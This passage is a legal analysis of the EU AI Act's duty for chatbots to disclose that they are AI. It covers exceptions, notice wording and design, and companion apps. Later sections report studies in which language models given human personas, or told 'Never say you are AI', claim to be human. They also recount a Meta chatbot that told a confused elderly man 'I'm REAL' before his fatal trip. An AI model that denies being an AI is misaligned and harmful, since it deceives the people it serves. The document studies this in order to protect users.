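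The Commission's treatment of deepfakes makes this reading look even less plausible. The Commission says that the assessment for deepfakes, "as opposed to Article 50(1)", should not rest on a hypothetical average person, and that it may be enough that the content would fool children or elderly people in the foreseeable audience. This contrast would disappear if the need for a chatbot notice also depended on the most easily confused users. Recital 132 does mention vulnerable groups, but the passage quoted in *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (Barata Mir, 2025) mentions them in connection with "implementing" the obligation, which fits the design of a notice better than the decision whether one is due.

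In a paper that the technology industry group CCIA published before the Guidelines, Barata Mir takes nearly the opposite view of the exception, calling it "broad". Barata Mir describes obviousness as a dynamic standard that depends on technology and on how much people know about AI. Providers would owe no notice where the risk of deception is clearly absent, and a very fast and comprehensive answer could reveal that it comes from an AI. The Commission argues instead that as AI systems write and speak more like humans, people find it harder to recognise them. The two arguments suit different products, because familiarity with AI helps people who visit a famous chatbot's website but does little for someone who receives a fluent email from an unknown sender.

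The Commission's own home-appliance example also contradicts a complete bar. The Commission says an oven that answers questions about roasting times needs no notice, even though children and grandparents use it.

The bar is best read as conditional. It applies to vulnerable people "for whom the interaction is less obvious", so the exception remains available where they would recognise the AI as readily as anyone else. The game example supports this reading, because the Commission requires the AI to be obvious to vulnerable players too, a condition that would be pointless if their presence alone ruled out the exception. A ten-year-old knows that the oven is a machine, but the oven example does not cover every talking device in the home. AKOS paraphrases it as a "home AI assistant", which might suggest a smart speaker, but a speaker that chats about the news does much more than operate an appliance.

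Consumer law also supports the Commission. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading marketing, also starts from the average consumer. But it judges a practice aimed at a particular group by that group's average member, and it gives extra protection to clearly identifiable groups of vulnerable consumers whom a trader could foreseeably affect. EU courts also tend to read exceptions to protective rules narrowly. And a missing notice can leave a person confiding in a machine they believe is human, whereas an unnecessary one only adds a line of text.

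These arguments justify assuming less attentive users for a product that many children use, but not requiring a notice for the sake of a small minority when the average user sees the AI at once. The Court of Justice may well reject that part of the Guidelines. Until it rules, the exception covers few consumer products beyond appliances, some games and machines that nobody could mistake for a living being. In *You talkin' to me?*, the law firm Ropes & Gray expects this narrow reading to lead to more notices on products that children or elderly people are likely to use. Even where the exception applies, EU consumer law may separately require a trader to tell buyers that a service runs on AI.

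### ChatGPT and a shop's "Copilot"

An adult who types ChatGPT's address into a browser would learn nothing new from a notice saying that it is an AI. She went there to use an AI, the site is famous for being one, and nothing on the page suggests that a person is waiting to reply.

However, the test covers ChatGPT's whole foreseeable audience, which is the general public, including a child who finds the page open on a parent's computer and an elderly man whose grandson set it up for him. On the wording of the Act, OpenAI, the provider, still has a strong case that no notice is needed, because the average visitor almost certainly knows that an AI is answering. Its case is weak under the Guidelines, because the Commission does not accept general awareness of chatbots as proof that people recognise one, and it may be less obvious to some of these users that they are talking to an AI. The law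 firm Reed Smith advises providers to assume that general-purpose chatbots will not qualify for the exemption.

The result could also differ between versions of the same product. A typed conversation on ChatGPT's own website is a borderline case for the exception. A phone call in a natural-sounding voice has no web address or web page, so the caller has much less evidence that they are talking to an AI.

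The online shop is an easier case. Suppose a furniture store opens a chat window with the title "Copilot" and the line "How can I help?" Its audience is anyone who might buy furniture. Some shoppers will know Copilot as Microsoft's AI assistant, but others will take it for a friendly word for a helper, since a copilot is a person. Shops have long had employees answer such chats, so the setting gives shoppers no reason to rule out a human.

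The Commission's helpdesk example matches this chat window almost exactly. The Commission also considers a generic reference to an "assistant" too ambiguous to serve as a notice, and "Copilot" is hardly clearer. Even on Barata Mir's broader reading, the chat needs a notice because it clearly risks deceiving people. If the same name appeared on a coding tool that only professional developers could open, the provider probably wouldn't need a notice.

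### Covert AI in criminal investigations

The second exception in Article 50(1) exists because the notice would defeat the purpose of some criminal investigations. If police use an AI system to pose as a buyer on a website for stolen bank cards, a label on the first message would end the operation. The European Commission's examples are an AI undercover agent and systems that investigators control while communicating online with possible suspects. The exception can apply even if the system can't run an investigation by itself.

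The exception requires a law authorising such use. According to the Commission, this can be EU law or national law that complies with EU law. The law must clearly specify the purposes and circumstances of the permitted use and protect the rights and freedoms of third parties. The Commission's May draft would also have required the law to specify the AI system. The Commission dropped this condition because the Act is technology-neutral, so a law can be enough if the use of AI generally falls within the activity it allows.

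This partly answers Barata Mir, who had asked whether the exception needs a separate criminal-law provision setting out the circumstances, the competent bodies and the safeguards. No AI-specific statute seems necessary, but older laws will cause disputes. For example, a national law might let "officers" use false identities online. That clearly authorises deception, but a defence lawyer could still argue that the legislators meant trained officers who answer for their conduct, not software that can talk to hundreds of suspects at once.

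The Commission extends the exception beyond the police to other EU and national public authorities, if the law authorises their use of the system. Its May draft also mentioned private actors such as security companies and financial institutions, but the final Guidelines leave them out. A bank that wants to use an AI decoy to keep fraudsters talking therefore cannot cite the Guidelines in support. The Act does not expressly limit the exception to public bodies, but the bank would still need a law that authorises the decoy.

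The Commission looks at the particular deployment, so a police force that uses one AI system for both undercover chats and lost-property enquiries must still let people asking about lost property know that they are talking to an AI. The provider is responsible for the notice, so it should ideally build one that the police can switch off only for authorised operations. The exception does not change the rules on evidence, so the police may still have to document the AI's role and disclose it in court.

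### Why the police chatbot must identify itself

The exception does not apply to systems that the public can use to report crimes. A woman who reports a burglary through a chatbot on a police website is not a suspect, and the police gain nothing by hiding the AI from her. She needs to know whether an officer has read her message that the burglar may still be in the house, and a notice that she is writing to an AI can prompt her to phone instead.

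The European Commission applies this rule to police chatbots that take reports, fraud-reporting portals run by banks or public authorities, and virtual assistants that collect statements from victims and witnesses, even if human officers later check what people have reported. The final version, unlike the May draft, also lists police phone lines for general enquiries. These services could not easily rely on the obviousness exception, since they are open to everyone and their users may be frightened or injured.

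### "Permitted by law" in Article 50(3)

Article 50(3) contains a similar exception for emotion recognition and biometric categorisation systems used to fight crime, but these must be "permitted by law" rather than "authorised by law", as chatbots must be. There must also be appropriate safeguards, and the use must comply with EU law. The European Commission treats the difference in wording as deliberate. It expects a law that explicitly authorises the use of a chatbot without disclosure, but for the systems in Article 50(3) it considers it enough that the rules on law enforcement powers permit their use without informing the people concerned.

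Detectives might use software to sort the people in surveillance footage by apparent age group. If the general rules on police powers let them do this without telling those people, they do not need a further law that expressly permits secrecy. The bans in Article 5 still apply. On the Commission's reading, a supermarket that analyses shoppers' faces for signs that they intend to steal does have to inform them, because even if it says it wants to prevent crime, it has no law enforcement powers.

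Article 50(3) also lacks the special rule for crime reports. If an AI agent takes reports on a police hotline while other software detects fear in callers' voices, the agent must identify itself as an AI. The police would not have to tell callers about the voice analysis if the law permits them to use it this way to investigate crime.

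## What a valid notice must say, when and how

A provider that cannot rely on either exception must give an AI notice, but the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 50* does not set out the wording. The Commission lets providers choose their own measures, taking the Guidelines into account, as long as the notice is clear, distinguishable, accessible and on time.

### What the notice must say

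Paragraph 35 of the European Commission's Guidelines requires the notice to make explicit that the other party is not human. Hints therefore don't count, even if an attentive customer could work out the truth from them. The Commission's sample wording, "You are interacting with an AI system", does not include "not a human", so providers need not add those words, although they help people who are unsure what an AI system is.

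The Commission's sample for phone calls, "This is an AI-powered assistant", is weaker because a company could also describe an employee who uses AI software as AI-powered support, and a caller might understand it that way. A provider can avoid this doubt by telling callers that they are talking to an AI.

Article 50 does not require users to tick a box or otherwise confirm that they have read the notice. The Commission asks whether people could easily overlook the notice under normal conditions, so a prominent line at the top of a chat should be enough even if a user ignores it.

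### Clear and distinguishable

The European Commission defines "clear" and "distinguishable" separately in paragraph 142. A notice is clear if the people concerned, including those with disabilities, can notice, easily understand and access it. It is distinguishable if they can easily tell it apart from other information and from its surroundings.

A notice can be distinguishable without being clear. For example, a shop might put an orange badge reading "LLM inside" at the top of its chat window. Customers could easily tell the badge apart from the delivery terms, but many would not know that LLM stands for large language model, or what that means for them.

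The reverse can happen in an online science-fiction game where AI controls some characters and people control others. If a character opens with "I am an artificial intelligence", the words are plain and hard to miss, but a player may take them for part of the story because nothing separates the notice from the fiction. A label outside the scene, in the style of the game's system messages, would solve the problem.

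The two tests overlap because information that blends into its surroundings is also hard to notice. The Commission's examples of notices that fail include those that appear only in a manual, under layers of menus or in terms of use that people often don't read. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) sums up the standard as information that people can perceive in practice.

### When the first interaction starts

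According to the European Commission, the first interaction with a chatbot takes place when a person launches a conversation. A notice that appears only in the chatbot's first reply comes too late for a customer who has already typed that her bank card was stolen. The chat window should therefore display the notice before she starts typing. If the chatbot sends the first message, that message can include the notice.

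The rule is less clear for returning users. The Commission expects a notice at least once at the start of each "interactive session", a term it does not define. Read literally, Article 50(5) might let one notice last for years, because a person has only one first interaction with a system. Presumably a customer who comes back the next day has started a new session, and one who spends two minutes looking for an order number has not. But conversations in messaging apps can run for months without a visible break. A provider that puts a permanent label beside the chatbot's name does not have to decide when a session ends.

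Such a label also helps when several people share a device, because the Commission applies the rule to each person's own first interaction. If a father asks a shop's chatbot about a washing machine on the family tablet and his daughter continues the conversation, that is her first interaction. The provider usually cannot see that someone else is typing, and an authority could hardly expect it to, but the provider can foresee that families share tablets. For deepfakes, the Commission wants later disclosures where it is foreseeable that people will miss the beginning, and the same reasoning fits a shared chat.

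When an employee hands a chat over to an AI, the customer's first interaction with the AI system begins at the handover. The notice is especially important here because the customer has just been talking to a person. A welcome line saying that "staff or AI" will answer is no better than one saying that the company "may" use AI. The provider should design the system to announce the change and switch the label before the AI's first message.

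Article 50(1) does not require an announcement when a human takes over from the AI. But an AI label left above an employee's messages would be false and could teach customers to ignore the label.

### Text, speech and icons

The European Commission accepts notices in text, sound or images and recommends combining them where appropriate, taking into account the resources of smaller companies. For text, it suggests plain-language labels, banners and greetings, if possible close to the field where people type. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a notice at the start of the session and a persistent badge near the input field as separate examples of compliance. A badge reading "AI chatbot" could well be enough by itself if it is prominent and visible from the moment the window opens.

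Voice systems should state aloud at the start that they are AI. The Commission allows distinctive tones as support, particularly for people with impaired vision, but not on their own, because a caller who hears only beeps has no reason to think an AI is speaking.

Icons and coloured frames can also be unclear. A sparkle symbol, which many apps use for AI features, could also mean that something is new. Even the letters "AI" beside a text box might refer to a tool that corrects the user's spelling. An icon works better next to a few words that identify the other party as an AI. The Commission describes icons and coloured frames as complements to text, although it also accepts an AI label at the top of an email.

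The Commission recommends standardised labels where they are available and appropriate. It has also finalised three EU icons, but none is designed to show that the other party in a chat is an AI. As Paul, Weiss explains, the icons are for deployers who label content under Article 50(4). One marks fully AI-generated content, another marks AI-modified content, and the third is a basic icon with an interactive second layer.

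### Five techniques that fail on their own

Paragraph 38 of the European Commission's Guidelines lists five techniques that are insufficient on their own. A provider may still use some of them alongside a proper notice.

It is not enough to disclose the AI only in terms and conditions, documentation or a web address. A customer who wants to return a pair of shoes will not read the terms before opening the chat, and an address ending in ".ai" does not show whether a person or an AI is answering.

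The second is a marking that only software can read, such as metadata or an invisible watermark. This may satisfy the separate duty to mark AI-generated content under Article 50(2), but the person reading the chat cannot see it.

Vague or misleading signals, such as the word "assistant", also do not count as valid notice. "Digital assistant" is better but could still describe an employee who works online. The Commission puts human-like representations in the same category if they may mislead users.

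The fourth technique is a general statement that does not identify the particular interaction, such as "Services on this website use AI". A bank could truthfully post this if it used AI only to detect fraud and translate its pages, and employees answered every chat. A customer therefore can't learn from the statement whether they are chatting with an AI.

The last is a purely technical description, such as "this system uses LLMs". The Commission objects that this does not explain the system's function, its implications for the user or its artificial origin. The objection is better read as a ban on using jargon in place of the plain fact that the user is interacting with an AI. A strict reading would require the notice to describe what the chatbot does and how it may affect people, but Article 50(1) does not require that much, and the Commission's own sample, "You are interacting with an AI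 system", contains no such description.

### Children and older people

Under Recital 132, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, providers should adapt the notice to people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, to the extent that the system is "intended" to interact with them. The European Commission extends this to systems "reasonably likely" to interact with them, so an online shop cannot ignore children just because it sells only to adults.

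If children may use the system, the notice must be child-friendly, suitable for their age and easy to understand. If children are part of the target audience, the Commission adds in a footnote that the notice must be engaging, as short and simple as possible, and in an official language of the country where the provider offers the service. It may use pictures, videos or characters. A reading app for eight-year-olds could show a drawing of a robot with the words "I'm a computer program, not a person". A friendly cartoon teacher might hold a child's attention just as well but would weaken the message.

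Under the same footnote, providers should give children the information gradually to help them remember it. Because Article 50(5) requires the notice by the first interaction, only further explanation can come later. A provider could say at once that the chatbot is an AI and later explain what an AI can get wrong.

The Commission recommends simplified wording, close to where the exchange takes place, for users with lower digital literacy, a group that includes some older people and many younger ones. It has no separate format for older people. A shop does not need a different notice for each group. One short sentence in large type will usually suit older people, schoolchildren and customers in a hurry.

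### Which accessibility laws apply

Article 50(5) refers to accessibility requirements in other laws, and the Commission names two of those laws. The older one, *Directive (EU) 2016/2102*, covers the websites and mobile apps of public sector bodies. These sites and apps must be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust, so a chatbot on a city's website must give its notice in a form that blind residents can perceive.

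The other is the European Accessibility Act, *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), which has applied since 28 June 2025. It covers online shopping, consumer banking, e-books and several other services, as well as products such as smartphones and ticket machines. Service providers must offer information about how the service works through more than one sensory channel, with adequate font size and sufficient contrast. They must provide an alternative for any non-text content. In consumer banking, the information must not exceed level B2, or upper intermediate, on the European scale of language ability.

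The Accessibility Act can apply to chats as well as to the shop's pages. *Inclusivity-by-design* (2025), by the law firm Freshfields, lists sales chats that lead directly to a purchase among the functions that must be accessible, and gives online chat as an example of an accessible support channel. But an app that mainly gives product information and doesn't let users buy anything arguably falls outside the rules for online shopping.

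Developers can find technical details in the European standard EN 301 549. According to Ireland's National Disability Authority (2026), the standards bodies published a new version on 2 September 2026, based on version 2.2 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a widely used set of rules for websites. The European Commission expects to cite it in the EU's Official Journal on 16 December. From then on, organisations that meet the standard will be presumed to comply with both directives. Until then, the 2021 version, based on version 2.1 of the web guidelines, remains in force.

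Some providers fall outside both directives, including service providers with fewer than ten employees whose annual turnover or balance sheet total does not exceed 2 million euros. In paragraph 144 of the Guidelines, the European Commission says that Article 50 adds no accessibility requirements of its own. But the Commission also includes accessibility for people with disabilities in its definition of "clear", which applies to every provider.

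The two statements are compatible if the exemption covers only the detailed requirements of the Accessibility Act. A shop with six employees would then not have to meet all of them. But if its notice is an image of text without a text alternative, a blind customer's screen reader cannot read it out. The customer does not learn that he is dealing with an AI, and Article 50(1) has no exception for small shops.

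### Emma from support

An online shoe shop has built its own chatbot, so it is the provider. The chat window shows a photograph of a woman and the greeting "Hi, I'm Emma from support". The words "We use AI" appear at the bottom of the web page, between the links to the privacy policy and the returns form. Like the furniture store with its "Copilot" chat, the shop cannot rely on the obviousness exception.

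The photograph is the most misleading part, because it is the kind of human-like representation that the European Commission rejects. The name is less of a problem, since many software products have human names. But "from support" places Emma in a department and, together with the photograph, suggests an employee, while nothing in the greeting indicates that Emma is an AI.

The footer mentions AI in words anyone can understand, and its timing is acceptable because it is on the page before the chat begins. But it is not clear, because it does not identify which service uses AI, and a customer could take it to mean the shoe recommendations. It is also not distinguishable, because it is easy to miss at the bottom of the page, especially on a phone, where the chat window may cover it.

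The two elements together do not make a valid notice either. A customer who has read the footer would still have to guess that it refers to Emma, while the photograph suggests that she is human. The window could mislead a blind customer even more. If the photograph's text alternative is "Emma, customer adviser", the screen reader describes what sounds like a human employee and may reach the footer only after everything else.

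The shop can correct the window with a few changes:

| Part of the page | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | Photograph of a woman | Simple robot drawing, with the text alternative "AI chatbot" |
| Title of the chat window | None | "AI chatbot", visible throughout the chat |
| Greeting | "Hi, I'm Emma from support" | "Hello! You are chatting with an AI system, not a person. I can help with orders and returns." |
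| Page footer | "We use AI" | Optional, with a link to further information |

The new greeting is explicit and easy to understand, and it appears as soon as the window opens. To make it distinguishable, the shop should put the sentence about AI on its own line, in type at least as large as the rest. The greeting would probably satisfy Article 50(1) without the new title, but the title helps customers who return to an open chat or take over someone else's device. The greeting and title must both be real text with sufficient contrast, in the page's language, and a screen reader should reach them before the input field.

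The shop could keep the name and call the chatbot "Emma, AI chatbot", because the Guidelines do not prohibit human names. Keeping the photograph would be riskier. The Commission wants providers to avoid any risk of deception throughout the interaction, and some customers may trust the face more than the label. If an employee joins the chat, the title should change to the employee's name, and the chatbot should say again that it is AI if it returns.

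### When people stop reading notices

Repeating a notice may help some customers but annoy others who have already seen it. The European Commission acknowledges the danger of "banner blindness", which McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* (2026) describes as users' habit of ignoring the information in website banners. Providers should therefore adapt notices to the context and audience and avoid disrupting the service where possible.

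The Commission considers a single prominent notice before the first interaction likely to suffice in most cases. It reserves periodic reminders for riskier situations, such as health advice or companion apps. It also favours consistent visual signs across a provider's services because it considers them easier to recognise and process. A small permanent label can inform someone who joins late without the interruption that a repeated pop-up would cause for everyone else.

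Other parts of the Guidelines increase the number of notices. Because the Commission reads the obviousness exception narrowly, many people will see a notice on a chatbot they already know is an AI. The session rule then requires the notice again each time they return. Someone who uses the same chatbot five times a day could see about 150 notices in a month.

The Commission does not say how many reminders are too many or how a provider should measure whether people still notice them. That leaves the provider to decide, and it may prefer a discreet notice for commercial reasons. The Commission's concern about habituation can justify fewer notices, but under Article 50(5) those that remain must be easy to see. A shop could not, for example, cite banner blindness to justify putting its label in small, pale grey type.

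## Companion apps, invented characters and the question "Are you human?"

One notice may be too few on a companion app, a chatbot product built for friendship, romance or emotional support, although people may stop reading notices they see too often. A woman who reads on the first evening that "Daniel" is an AI may exchange thousands of messages with him over the next few months. The app can tell her at the start, remind her later, and answer truthfully if she asks. An app that does one of these may not do the others. For example, it could show a clear notice at the start and still let Daniel insist that he is human.

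### What paragraph 40 requires

In paragraph 40 of the Guidelines, the European Commission says reminders are "likely to be necessary" in riskier cases, where the usual single notice is not enough. The requirement is firmer when someone asks about the system's nature or the origin of the interaction, or when the conversation suggests that the person is probably misled or confused about this. Providers "must" then ensure that the system discloses that it is an AI.

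The riskier cases include conversations with children or elderly people, advice on money, law or health, and long exchanges in which users are distressed or may develop addiction-like habits. The Commission names AI companions because users may become attached to or dependent on them. A lonely fifteen-year-old who talks to Daniel every night fits several of these descriptions. The Commission sets no interval for reminders, but it mentions "context-aware disclosures", which presumably respond to the conversation instead of a clock. One might appear, for instance, when a user offers to pay for Daniel's train ticket.

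How much of this follows from the Act is debatable. Article 50(5) requires the information by the first interaction, so a provider could argue that a clear notice at the start is enough and that the Commission added the reminders itself. The rule on answers has a stronger basis, because Article 50(1) requires systems to be designed so that people are informed they are interacting with an AI. If Daniel tells a user that he is human, she is no longer informed, even if she read a notice months ago.

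A provider might also argue that people who install an AI companion need no notice because it is obviously an AI. The Commission reads the exception for obvious cases so narrowly that few companion apps could rely on it. Under the Act, obviousness also depends on the circumstances, which surely include what the system tells people about itself.

### Inside the story and outside it

Some users want a companion character, such as Daniel, to be human, at least in fiction. Suppose a user and the system are writing a vampire novel together, and Daniel is a ship's doctor in it. If her heroine asks the doctor whether he is human, the question is part of the story, and the system can reply as he would. If the user then writes that she has wondered for weeks whether a real man is typing, she is asking about the system. It should tell her plainly that it is an AI and that no person is writing the messages,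 and only then offer to continue the story.

In *Disclosure By Design* (2026), Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, propose a rule for sorting such questions. They distinguish a system's identity, which is a fact, from its role, which it can perform. Under their rule, a system may answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" or "Are you a maths tutor?" because neither answer contradicts its being an AI, but it must always answer "Are you a human?" truthfully.

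Developers can easily test a rule that depends on the wording of the question. But in the vampire novel, "Are you human?" is about the doctor. "Will you be waiting at the station?" mentions neither humans nor AI, but someone who asks it in earnest has badly misunderstood the situation. The Commission's second trigger, apparent confusion, covers that case.

If it is unclear whether the user is asking sincerely or as part of the story, the system can answer both questions by saying that it is an AI and that the doctor is human in the story. This interrupts the scene for one sentence, but playing along with a sincere question could leave the user believing the doctor is a real person.

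Gausen and colleagues considered a simpler solution, a fixed phrase such as "AI alert" that would make any system identify itself. They rejected it because it would protect only people who know the phrase, and anyone who wanted to disable it would know which words to train the model to ignore.

Who asked for the human character also matters. A user who tells the app never to break character has agreed to a fiction, but she can still sincerely ask later whether it is human, and under the Guidelines, her earlier instruction does not override that question. If a company gives the instruction, the user has not agreed to any fiction, so the system should answer truthfully. A blacksmith character in a single-player game may keep claiming to be human if the game meets the conditions of the obviousness exception, because the duty in Article 50(1) then does not apply.

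### How often models claim to be human

Companies can create a character by giving a general language model a system prompt, a set of instructions that users normally do not see. To test how such prompts affect honesty, Gausen and colleagues put 20 versions of the identity question to six text models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's V3, in 7,000 trials per model. As "a helpful assistant", most models almost always disclosed that they were AI. When the prompt described a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most did so in under half of the trials, although nothing in the prompt told them to hide it. When the researchers added that Jane must not say she is AI under any circumstance, every text model disclosed it in fewer than 1.5% of trials.

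*RealityTest* (2026), a later benchmark from the same institute, used questions from ordinary people. The researchers showed 784 participants in 49 countries short scenarios and asked what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31% of the 3,152 replies asked directly. Others asked questions such as "Are you married?" or requested a video call, and 37% did not probe at all. A provider that tests its chatbot only with "Are you an AI?" will miss most of what users say when they are unsure.

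The researchers then asked 17 text models the direct questions in roles such as a bank's adviser, a dating match or an AI companion, again with no instruction about disclosure. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI in about 92% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 86%, compared with 30% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 13% for GPT-4o and 8% for Mistral Large. A model that didn't disclose may have dodged the question rather than lied. Across the full evaluation, 45% of responses disclosed that the speaker was an AI, 20% were evasive and 35% claimed to be human.

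The disclosure rate in *RealityTest* was comparatively high in companion scenarios, at 61%, but only 17% in dating scenarios, possibly because a prompt for an AI companion need not present the character as a person. When the researchers added "Never say you are AI" to the prompts of the best performers, disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Twenty turns of earlier conversation raised the rate in some scenarios and lowered it in others, so a model that answers truthfully in a user's first conversation may not do so months later.

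*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, reports the lowest disclosure rate. The researchers told GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 to keep up a human persona, then confronted each model 100 times using five prompts, from "Are you a bot?" to an appeal that deceiving people with AI is unethical. No model disclosed that it was an AI in any of the 300 answers.

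*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download, by giving them the roles of human professionals and asking about their expertise, for example how they had acquired their knowledge. The models acknowledged being AI in more than 99% of answers without such a role, but in only 36% with one. Some described medical school and surgical training that they never had. A health app that answers as an experienced surgeon could mislead its users in this way without anyone asking whether it is human.

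A single sentence in the prompt can make a model more likely to disclose that it is AI. When Diep told the "neurosurgeon" to answer honestly if asked about its true nature, disclosure rose from 23% to 67%, whereas a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26%. But such a sentence does little if a business customer wants to hide the AI. Gausen and colleagues put "Always disclose you are AI when asked" before prompts that told models to conceal it, and disclosure stayed below 25%. Their recommendations include training models to disclose that they are AI regardless of the prompt, and adding filters that detect the question and correct the answer.

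Models released since then may do better, and a finished app may already contain such filters. But Article 50(1) binds the provider of the finished system, so the provider needs to test that system in the roles it will play for users, and not rely on a good score for the underlying model as a plain assistant.

### "I'm REAL"

In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey, packed a bag to visit a young woman in New York he knew from Facebook Messenger. She was "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character that Meta had created. Wongbandue had suffered a stroke some years earlier, and his wife had booked a dementia screening because he was increasingly confused. Hurrying to catch his train, he fell, injured his head and neck, and died three days later. The Reuters journalist Horwitz (2025) reported the case that August in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*.

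The family gave Reuters the transcript of the chats, which is about a thousand words long. Billie flirted with him, professed feelings for him and suggested they meet. He wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused, and he repeatedly asked whether she was real. "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" the chatbot replied. When he asked where she lived, it gave him a street address and a door code.

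Meta did put a line at the top of the chat saying that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate, but Billie's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared under her name in smaller type. Her picture had a blue check mark beside it, which Meta says signals that a profile is authentic.

Article 50 did not apply to this chat. If it had, the line at the top might have counted as a first notice, because it was plainly worded and there from the start. But that line was gone by the time Wongbandue needed it, and only the two letters under the character's name still disclosed that it was AI. Even a user who noticed everything on the screen would have had to weigh that small label against a check mark and the character's own assurance that it was real. A more prominent label might have helped, but the obvious remedy was for the chatbot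 to answer truthfully. Both of the Commission's triggers were present, because Wongbandue asked the question and said he was confused.

His daughter thought a true answer would probably have kept him at home, though nobody can know. His family had tried and failed to talk him out of the trip, but they did not yet know that the friend in New York was a chatbot, so they could not tell him.

The reply did not break Meta's rules either. The company's internal standards, which Reuters saw, did not restrict chatbots from telling users they were real people. Meta declined to explain why it allowed this. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Meta's characters were still telling a Reuters reporter that they were real.

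### What companion apps display

Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters, labelled its chats "This is A.I." in January 2026. Gausen and colleagues reproduce the label and note how small it is. They suspect the design may be intentional, preserving immersion while technically meeting transparency rules. The company told Reuters in 2025 that it prominently informs users that its characters are not real people. The label's wording is clear enough to satisfy the Guidelines, so a dispute would be about whether people notice it.

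The Character.AI and Meta character screens described here predate the EU duty, so they do not show whether either company changed them for EU users in August 2026. People generally install Replika, another large companion app, because they want an AI companion. Even so, its product description cannot replace a notice in the app, and users' knowledge of what they installed does not settle how the companion should answer if they ask a year later whether it is human.

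Users create most of the characters on Meta's platforms from a template that Meta supplies. Someone who writes a backstory for fun presumably does not become the provider of an AI system. Meta therefore has to ensure that the notice appears and that the question "Are you human?" gets a truthful answer, even with characters that none of its employees has seen.

### Every three hours in New York and California

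Two American states, New York and California, have set fixed intervals for reminders. New York's rule has been in force since 5 November 2025, and its wording appears in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025). California adopted its law, SB 243, in the same year, and LegiScan's *CA SB243* reproduces it. The table compares both laws with the Commission's reading of Article 50(1).

| | New York | California (SB 243) | EU Guidelines |
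|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | Every user, but once a day is enough | Known minors always; others if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human | Every user, by the first interaction at the latest, unless the AI is obvious |
| Reminders | At least every three hours of continuing use | At least every three hours for known minors, with a suggestion to take a break | Likely to be necessary for companion apps, with no set interval |
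| Answer when a user asks | No specific rule | No specific rule | The system must disclose that it is an AI |

An earlier version of California's bill, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have required a notice to all users at the start and every three hours. The final version requires companies to notify adults only if a reasonable person would be misled into believing that the companion is human. Skadden, in *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), finds this test unclear and suggests that companies may want to give the notice anyway, since users can sue. In September 2026, California enacted stricter laws for children, including limits on chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

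New York's law is narrower than Article 50 in another respect. It does not cover systems that businesses use solely for customer service, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. But in the EU, a shop's chatbot needs a notice too.

With a fixed interval, companies know what to build, and an authority can check compliance by timing the reminders. But three hours is long for a conversation. Someone who talks to a companion for twenty minutes four times a day might see one notice a day in New York and never a reminder. The Guidelines would probably require reminders for the same person, because they tie reminders to the risks of the situation and not to hours of continuous use. Wongbandue's whole exchange was about a thousand words long, so a three-hour timer would probably never have triggered a reminder, and neither state's rule specifies what the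 chatbot should have answered when he asked whether it was real.

The EU's standard can cover such cases, but companies cannot be sure what satisfies it. Authorities in different member states may disagree, for example, about whether an hourly reminder is enough. Some providers will probably adopt the three-hour interval everywhere because they already need it for New York. That interval would fit the Guidelines poorly if most of their users chat in short sessions.

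### Can a reminder do harm?

The New York lawmaker Alex Bores defended the reminders in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He argued that people may know they are talking to an AI and still begin to treat it as a human with emotions, and that a reminder interrupts this before an attachment forms. The state governor gave a related aim, to "interrupt extended use", in *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, published by Flack Broadcasting.

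Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, dispute the reasoning behind such laws. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their opinion paper of February 2026. They cite several studies in which people in relationships with chatbots knew their companion was not human and still became strongly attached. If people become attached without believing the chatbot is human, telling them it is an AI will not prevent the attachment.

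They also think that reminders could backfire. People often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge or tease them, and confiding makes them feel closer to it. A reminder might therefore encourage the attachment it is meant to prevent. Laestadius also warned, according to WUWM, that what people tell a chatbot is not protected as it would be with a doctor or lawyer.

The two researchers worry most about isolated users. Someone whose only source of support is a chatbot may feel lonelier when reminded that it is not a person. They fear that in extreme cases a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts, because a user may come to believe that leaving this reality is the only way to join the companion. Campos-Castillo points out that a young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message.

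The first of these arguments has the strongest evidence, but it concerns people who know they are talking to an AI, so it does not help decide what to do for someone like Wongbandue. The claim that reminders cause harm is still a hypothesis. The two researchers infer it from what users say about their companions, without comparing users who received reminders with users who did not. Michigan State University (2026) reports that they urge others to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best.

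The evidence for reminders is just as indirect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a study by Folk and Dunn in which people who felt emotionally isolated later used chatbots more for company, and greater use predicted more emotional isolation four months later. This is a reason to worry about heavy use, but suggesting a break or limiting sessions addresses heavy use more directly than a reminder that the chatbot is AI. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) studied 183 people to see how far the social effects of companions depend on anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in nonhuman things. Bores wants to interrupt that habit, but by his own account it persists in people who know the facts, so repeating the facts may not change it.

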